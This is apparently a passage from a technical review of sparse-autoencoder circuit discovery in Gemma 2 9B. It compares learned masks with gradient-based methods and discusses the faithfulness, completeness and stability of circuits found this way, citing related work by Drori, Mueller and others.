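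The result doesn't establish the duplicate rule, however. Caples and colleagues print only one pair of prompts, and every age in both begins with 1. The model may have retrieved the 18 next to "Ethan", or it may have predicted "1" because the variable is called "age" and holds numbers from 11 to 19. A natural control is a reversed dictionary that doesn't contain the name. If the model then predicts "Traceback", the repeated name caused the mistake, but if it still predicts "1", the unusual format probably did. Ages with different first digits would show whether the model retrieves Ethan's number.

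The probabilities also suggest that the rule is incomplete. "Ethan" is a duplicate in both prompts, so a model that relied on duplicates alone should give both similar odds of "Traceback" against "1". But the odds were at least 40 times higher for the reversed dictionary. Gemma evidently detects some sign that the lookup will fail, but that sign has too little effect on its prediction.

The repeated first digit also limits what the circuit can explain. If all the training prompts use ages from 11 to 19, as the printed ones do, the model can choose between "1" and "Traceback" without retrieving anyone's age. The circuit would then explain how Gemma checks for a name, but not how it finds the matching value. The duplicate rule also can't explain list indexing, where a valid index and an invalid one can both occur in the list. Caples and colleagues left the other circuits for later work.

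Kharlapenko and colleagues tested their explanation of in-context learning more directly. They had found latents that detect a task in the examples and others that carry it out on a new word. They ablated the detecting latents, held the attention patterns fixed, and measured how much the activity of the latents that carry out the task fell. The drop was substantial for most tasks but weak for two. They also found that ablating one task's circuit mostly left unrelated tasks intact. An equivalent test on Gemma 9B would be to ablate the duplicate token latents on the reversed prompt and check whether "Traceback" becomes more likely.

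### Is the method useful for anything else?

Daniels listed as a weakness the lack of any "downstream" application, meaning a practical use beyond describing the circuit. He also said the work recombined existing tools and applied them to narrow tasks. Caples and colleagues replied that they had used a circuit to find a bug in Gemma and might try to fix it.

Daniels apologised for missing the case study and edited his review. He now accepted that finding the bug was a downstream application. He explained that he had meant beating methods that don't look inside the model, and conceded that this was probably too high a bar for a paper of this kind. He also called his broader criticism too harsh, since scaling up SAE circuits had been an open problem. He wrote that he had been trying to say the results were marginally useful and unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubted mechanistic interpretability.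 In his reply to the team, he also wrote that he regretted his initial negative reaction or had been wrong about it.

Caples and colleagues also planned to repeat an experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender bias from a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then applied a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which they found the classifier's circuit, inspected the latents, and ablated those that had nothing to do with the profession. In Gemma 2 2B, they ablated 43 of 46 latents and retrained the classifier on the same biased data. Its accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 67.7% to 95.0%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

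The experiment turned out to be a weak test, because a much simpler method can match SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a LessWrong post, reports that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training gave an accuracy of 93.7% with Pythia-70M, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. That result used an earlier layer of the model; on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, the simple method reached only 86.5%. The post also reports that ablating just ten latents right after the embedding, where the model has only processed single tokens, achieved most of what SHIFT did before retraining. It credits Diego Caples with sharing this finding first.

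Marks agreed that deleting gendered words could match SHIFT on this task. He later wrote that the task had been easier than expected, which made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thought SHIFT had the advantage of being able to reveal a misleading cue that nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing the cue in advance. The dictionary circuit was useful in this way because it suggested what kind of prompt would fool the model. But a programmer might have found the same bug by trying odd dictionaries for an hour, and Caples and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

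## Does a small masked circuit show what the model really does?

A mask trained to reproduce an output could select latents that together produce the right answer in a different way from the model. Integrated gradients (IG) at least estimates what each latent does in the intact model, whereas mask training only measures the output of the ablated model. Caples and colleagues raised this problem and tested their circuits for completeness and stability. The results were good, but a circuit that misdescribes the model could pass the same tests.

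For example, suppose a model has four latents, and each adds a fixed amount to the logit difference unless it is ablated: A₁ = 1.5, A₂ = 1.5, P = 3 and Q = −3. The total is 3, and because Q always cancels P, the model's answer depends on A₁ and A₂. But a mask that keeps only P also gives 3, and the penalty is smaller for one latent than for two.

| | Full model | Circuit containing only P |
|---|---|---|
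| Training prompt | 3 | 3 |
| Training prompt, P ablated | 0 | 0 |
| New prompt where P and Q are inactive | 3 | 0 |

This circuit is perfectly faithful on the training prompts, and ablating it also destroys the full model's performance, so the mistake shows up only on a new kind of prompt.

### Completeness

For the first completeness test, Caples and colleagues took a 55-node circuit for subject–verb agreement and drew five random subsets of 14 nodes. They mean-ablated each subset in both the circuit and the full model, then compared the two logit differences. If the model made little use of these latents, ablating them would lower the circuit's logit difference but barely change the model's. Many of the points were close to the line of equality, so the model makes at least some use of the circuit as a whole.

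Five subsets can't establish this for each latent, though. A given latent has a (41/55)⁵, or 23%, chance of being in none of them, so about 13 of the 55 were probably never ablated in this test. The others were ablated in groups, so a few important latents could account for the whole effect.

They also ablated all 55 nodes at once, and the logit difference fell to chance level (zero) in both the circuit and the full model. This was bound to happen in the circuit because, with every latent at its average, the later layers receive the same input for every prompt. The average logit difference is then zero if half the subjects are singular and half plural. The full model's result is more informative because its other latents kept their real values and were still not enough to produce the answer.

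However, the four-SAE layout makes this test easier to pass. Without error nodes, all information has to go through each SAE in turn, so removing everything about the subject's number at one of the four layers is enough to bring the model to chance. The circuit could lack important latents at the other three layers and still get a perfect result. Ablating the circuit's latents one layer at a time would show whether any layer lacks important latents.

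Marks and colleagues had used a version of this test that ablates whole circuits of many sizes and tracks how the full model's performance falls as the circuits grow. On agreement and dictionary lookup, the mask and IG both brought the logit difference close to zero, and IG sometimes came slightly closer. This is unsurprising because IG selects latents by how much removing them would harm the intact model, which is nearly what the test measures.

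### Latents that the mask leaves out

Completeness tests are better at detecting missing copies of the same information. The reader who compared the mask to lasso regression was worried about this, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already demonstrated it in a tiny transformer. Two attention heads, x and y, each output 1, and an MLP computes

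1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

In one test model, the result is 1 if either of two heads is on, and 0 if both are off. A learned mask and ACDC each found only one of the two heads, and a gradient score found neither.

With one head on, the output is already 1, so a mask that also kept the other would incur a second penalty for no improvement. The gradient is zero because the function is flat when both heads are on. IG would also fail, since the function stays flat from x = 1 to x = 0 while y is 1. Ablating the mask's circuit in the full model would reveal the missing head, because that head would keep the output at 1. The near-zero scores for Gemma 9B therefore suggest that the circuits don't leave an important backup copy at every layer.

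The reader also worried about latents that matter only in combination. If two latents contribute the product of their values, the gradient in favour of keeping one is proportional to how far the other is switched on. Early in training, both are only partly on, so this gradient is weaker than it would be in the finished circuit. If the penalty outweighs the gradient, both latents switch off, and the gradient for keeping each one shrinks as the other does so. The usual remedy in ordinary regression is to add a penalty on squared coefficients, but the reader doubted that this would suit circuits, which need the strong push towards few nodes.

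### Stability

To test stability, Caples and colleagues trained ten masks with different sparsity multipliers, which produced circuits of different sizes. Latents in the smaller circuits were nearly always in the larger ones too, so the researchers concluded that the method reliably identifies a core set of latents.

The test shows that the result doesn't depend much on the strength of the penalty. The report includes no test across random seeds, so we don't know whether another run with the same penalty would select the same latents. If the ten runs started from the same switch values and used the prompts in the same order, that alone may have led them to select the same latents. A stable result can also be wrong. In the example with P and Q, the mask would select P over a wide range of penalties.

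Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) varied the random starting values of their masks in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, and the size and faithfulness of their circuits hardly changed. But two circuits can match in size and faithfulness and still consist of different parts, so a test for Gemma 9B should also measure how many latents the circuits share.

### Why did the mask win this time?

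Researchers had used learned masks to find circuits before. When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, they compared it with subnetwork probing, an existing method for finding the part of a network that holds some linguistic information. They adapted subnetwork probing to train a mask over attention heads and MLPs so that the remaining parts reproduce the model's predictions. Marks had this comparison in mind when he asked why masks now did so much better than gradient scores.

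The switch from overlap to faithfulness, one of the reasons Caples and colleagues gave, can't be the whole explanation. Conmy and colleagues also measured how closely circuits of a given size reproduced the model's predictions on induction, where a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, and ACDC did slightly better than the mask.

Their results further support Marks's suggestion that earlier comparisons had mixed up nodes and connections. They included a gradient score that differs from attribution patching only by an absolute value, and they scored every method on both nodes and connections. The table gives the node scores when each method used the task's own metric. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the circuit found by hand, and 0.5 is chance.

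| Task in GPT-2 small or a smaller language model | Mask | Gradient score | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a Python docstring | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| IOI | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Masks had already beaten a gradient score on nodes, even by the older metric. But the gradient score did better on two tiny models compiled from hand-written programs, and ACDC beat the mask on all three language tasks with KL divergence instead.

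Bhaskar and colleagues then trained masks on connections instead of nodes and got much better results. On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, they compared GPT-2 small circuits that left out about 97% of the connections. With 200 training examples, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for their mask, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for attribution patching. Their method also recovered the exact circuits of two compiled models.

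They then studied CodeLlama-13B, which is larger than Gemma 2 9B. A circuit with 1,041 of its 3.9 million connections solved logic puzzles with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. Finding the circuit required 32 H100 GPUs. Daniels noted that Caples and colleagues hadn't cited this paper, and argued that their innovation was applying learned masks to SAE circuits, not the masks themselves. That seems right. Caples and colleagues thanked him for the reference.

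But masks don't always win. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a shared benchmark for circuit methods. One of its scores measures how far a method's circuits are from full faithfulness, averaged over many sizes. Zero is perfect, and random circuits score about 0.7. They tested a mask on connections and two versions of IG:

| Model and task | Mask | IG on inputs | IG on activations |
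|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The mask needed too much memory for the larger models, including Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues point out that the mask considers many connections at once but still isn't the best method. This is evidence against Caples and colleagues' view that the mask does better because it selects parts jointly. IG may have done unusually badly on Gemma 9B because it handles jumps in the SAEs poorly.

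It is also unclear whether SAE latents are better units for a mask than the plain entries of the activation vector. In a separate test, Mueller and colleagues trained masks to locate a single concept in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They judged each mask by whether swapping the selected units' values between two prompts changed the output as expected. When the concept was the answer to a multiple-choice question, masks over Gemma Scope latents succeeded 76% of the time on average across layers, compared with 89% for masks over plain entries. The two kinds of mask did about equally well on arithmetic and facts about cities.

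Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits of SAE latents. They select neurons with gradients instead of a mask, so their work can't replace the comparison on neurons that Marks proposed.

### Circuits for tasks the model can't do

A flexible enough search may find a circuit for an ability the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by scrambling the weights of a small model and searching for circuits that reproduced the original model's output on induction. All the methods did much better on the intact model, but the mask had some success on the scrambled one, mainly with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues concluded that masks and gradient scores are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

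A later dispute gives stronger evidence. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a given loss when all other activations were replaced with their average over the training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Ablating a circuit's few nodes severely harmed the full model's performance on that task.

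One circuit also led to a correct prediction about the full model. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. But Gao and colleagues warn that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other prompts wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

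*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with small models trained on children's stories. The main results mostly replicated, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task in which "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when", and the same sentence about Leo should continue with "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the required word more than 95% probability. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense version was only a little harder.

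Some nodes also changed their function. In a circuit for a simplified IOI task, one node was positive at the last token if the first name was female, and it suppressed "him". In the original model, the node's value at that token didn't depend on the first name, so a label based on its behaviour in the circuit would have been wrong for the model.

The most worrying result concerns prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". Drori pruned only on prompts with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting values and data orders, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss.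 Many of those circuits performed well on the prompts used to find them but nearly always failed on same-gender prompts, so they had used the wrong rule.

### Does this apply to Gemma 9B?

Drori's models had two layers and no SAEs. The faithfulness experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. Caples and colleagues used mean ablation from the start.

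The training target also matters. Drori rewarded the mask for getting the task right, whereas Caples and colleagues rewarded it for matching the model's logit difference. In the nonsense task, the model presumably has no useful preference between "when" and "is", so a mask that only had to match the model could switch nearly everything off. Training this way should avoid producing circuits for abilities the model lacks. It wouldn't prevent the error with the two names, because both rules give the same answers on the training prompts.

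Gemma 9B's larger size could make this problem worse, because more latents means more ways to keep one latent while ablating another that normally cancels it. But most SAE latents are inactive on any one prompt, which reduces the number of possible masks that differ in effect.

Drori also found that layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, could artificially boost pruned models. Ablation shrinks the activations, so the final normalisation multiplies what is left by a larger factor, and a small contribution to the right answer becomes a large one. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, these circuits matched the original model's behaviour better for one of the models tested but worse for another. Gemma 2 has a similar normalisation step. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the activations,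 which probably makes this less of a problem, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in the Gemma 9B circuits.

Caples and colleagues came closest to Drori's test on new prompts with the reversed dictionary, where the circuit predicted a mistake by the full model. If the training prompts for agreement always had a plural second noun, a similar test could use a singular one, as in "The carpenter that the dancer praises". Training masks from many random seeds and comparing their predictions on such prompts would also be useful.

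### Adversarial ablation

A commenter on Drori's post had seen similar failures when pruning models whose weights had been split into simpler components. The commenter argued that, with a large enough set of nodes, one can get almost any result by ablating important nodes that normally cancel others. The commenter proposed that a circuit should pass only if it works whichever of the nodes outside it are ablated, not just when all of them are. In practice, this means using gradient ascent to train a second, adversarial mask over those outside nodes to make the loss as high as possible.

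In the example at the start of this section, the adversary would leave Q on, and the circuit containing only P would fall from 3 to 0. But the circuit of A₁ and A₂ would also fall to 0, since 1.5 + 1.5 − 3 = 0. Only the circuit with all four latents would stay at 3. Adversarial ablation can therefore expose a false explanation, but it also makes circuits larger, because they must include latents whose effects cancel.

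The adversary also needs limits, because if it could choose different nodes for each prompt, it might break even a faithful circuit by combining small random effects. The commenter therefore makes it choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts. A milder alternative is to leave a random subset of the other nodes on at each training step. Caples and colleagues could add this to their method without training new SAEs.
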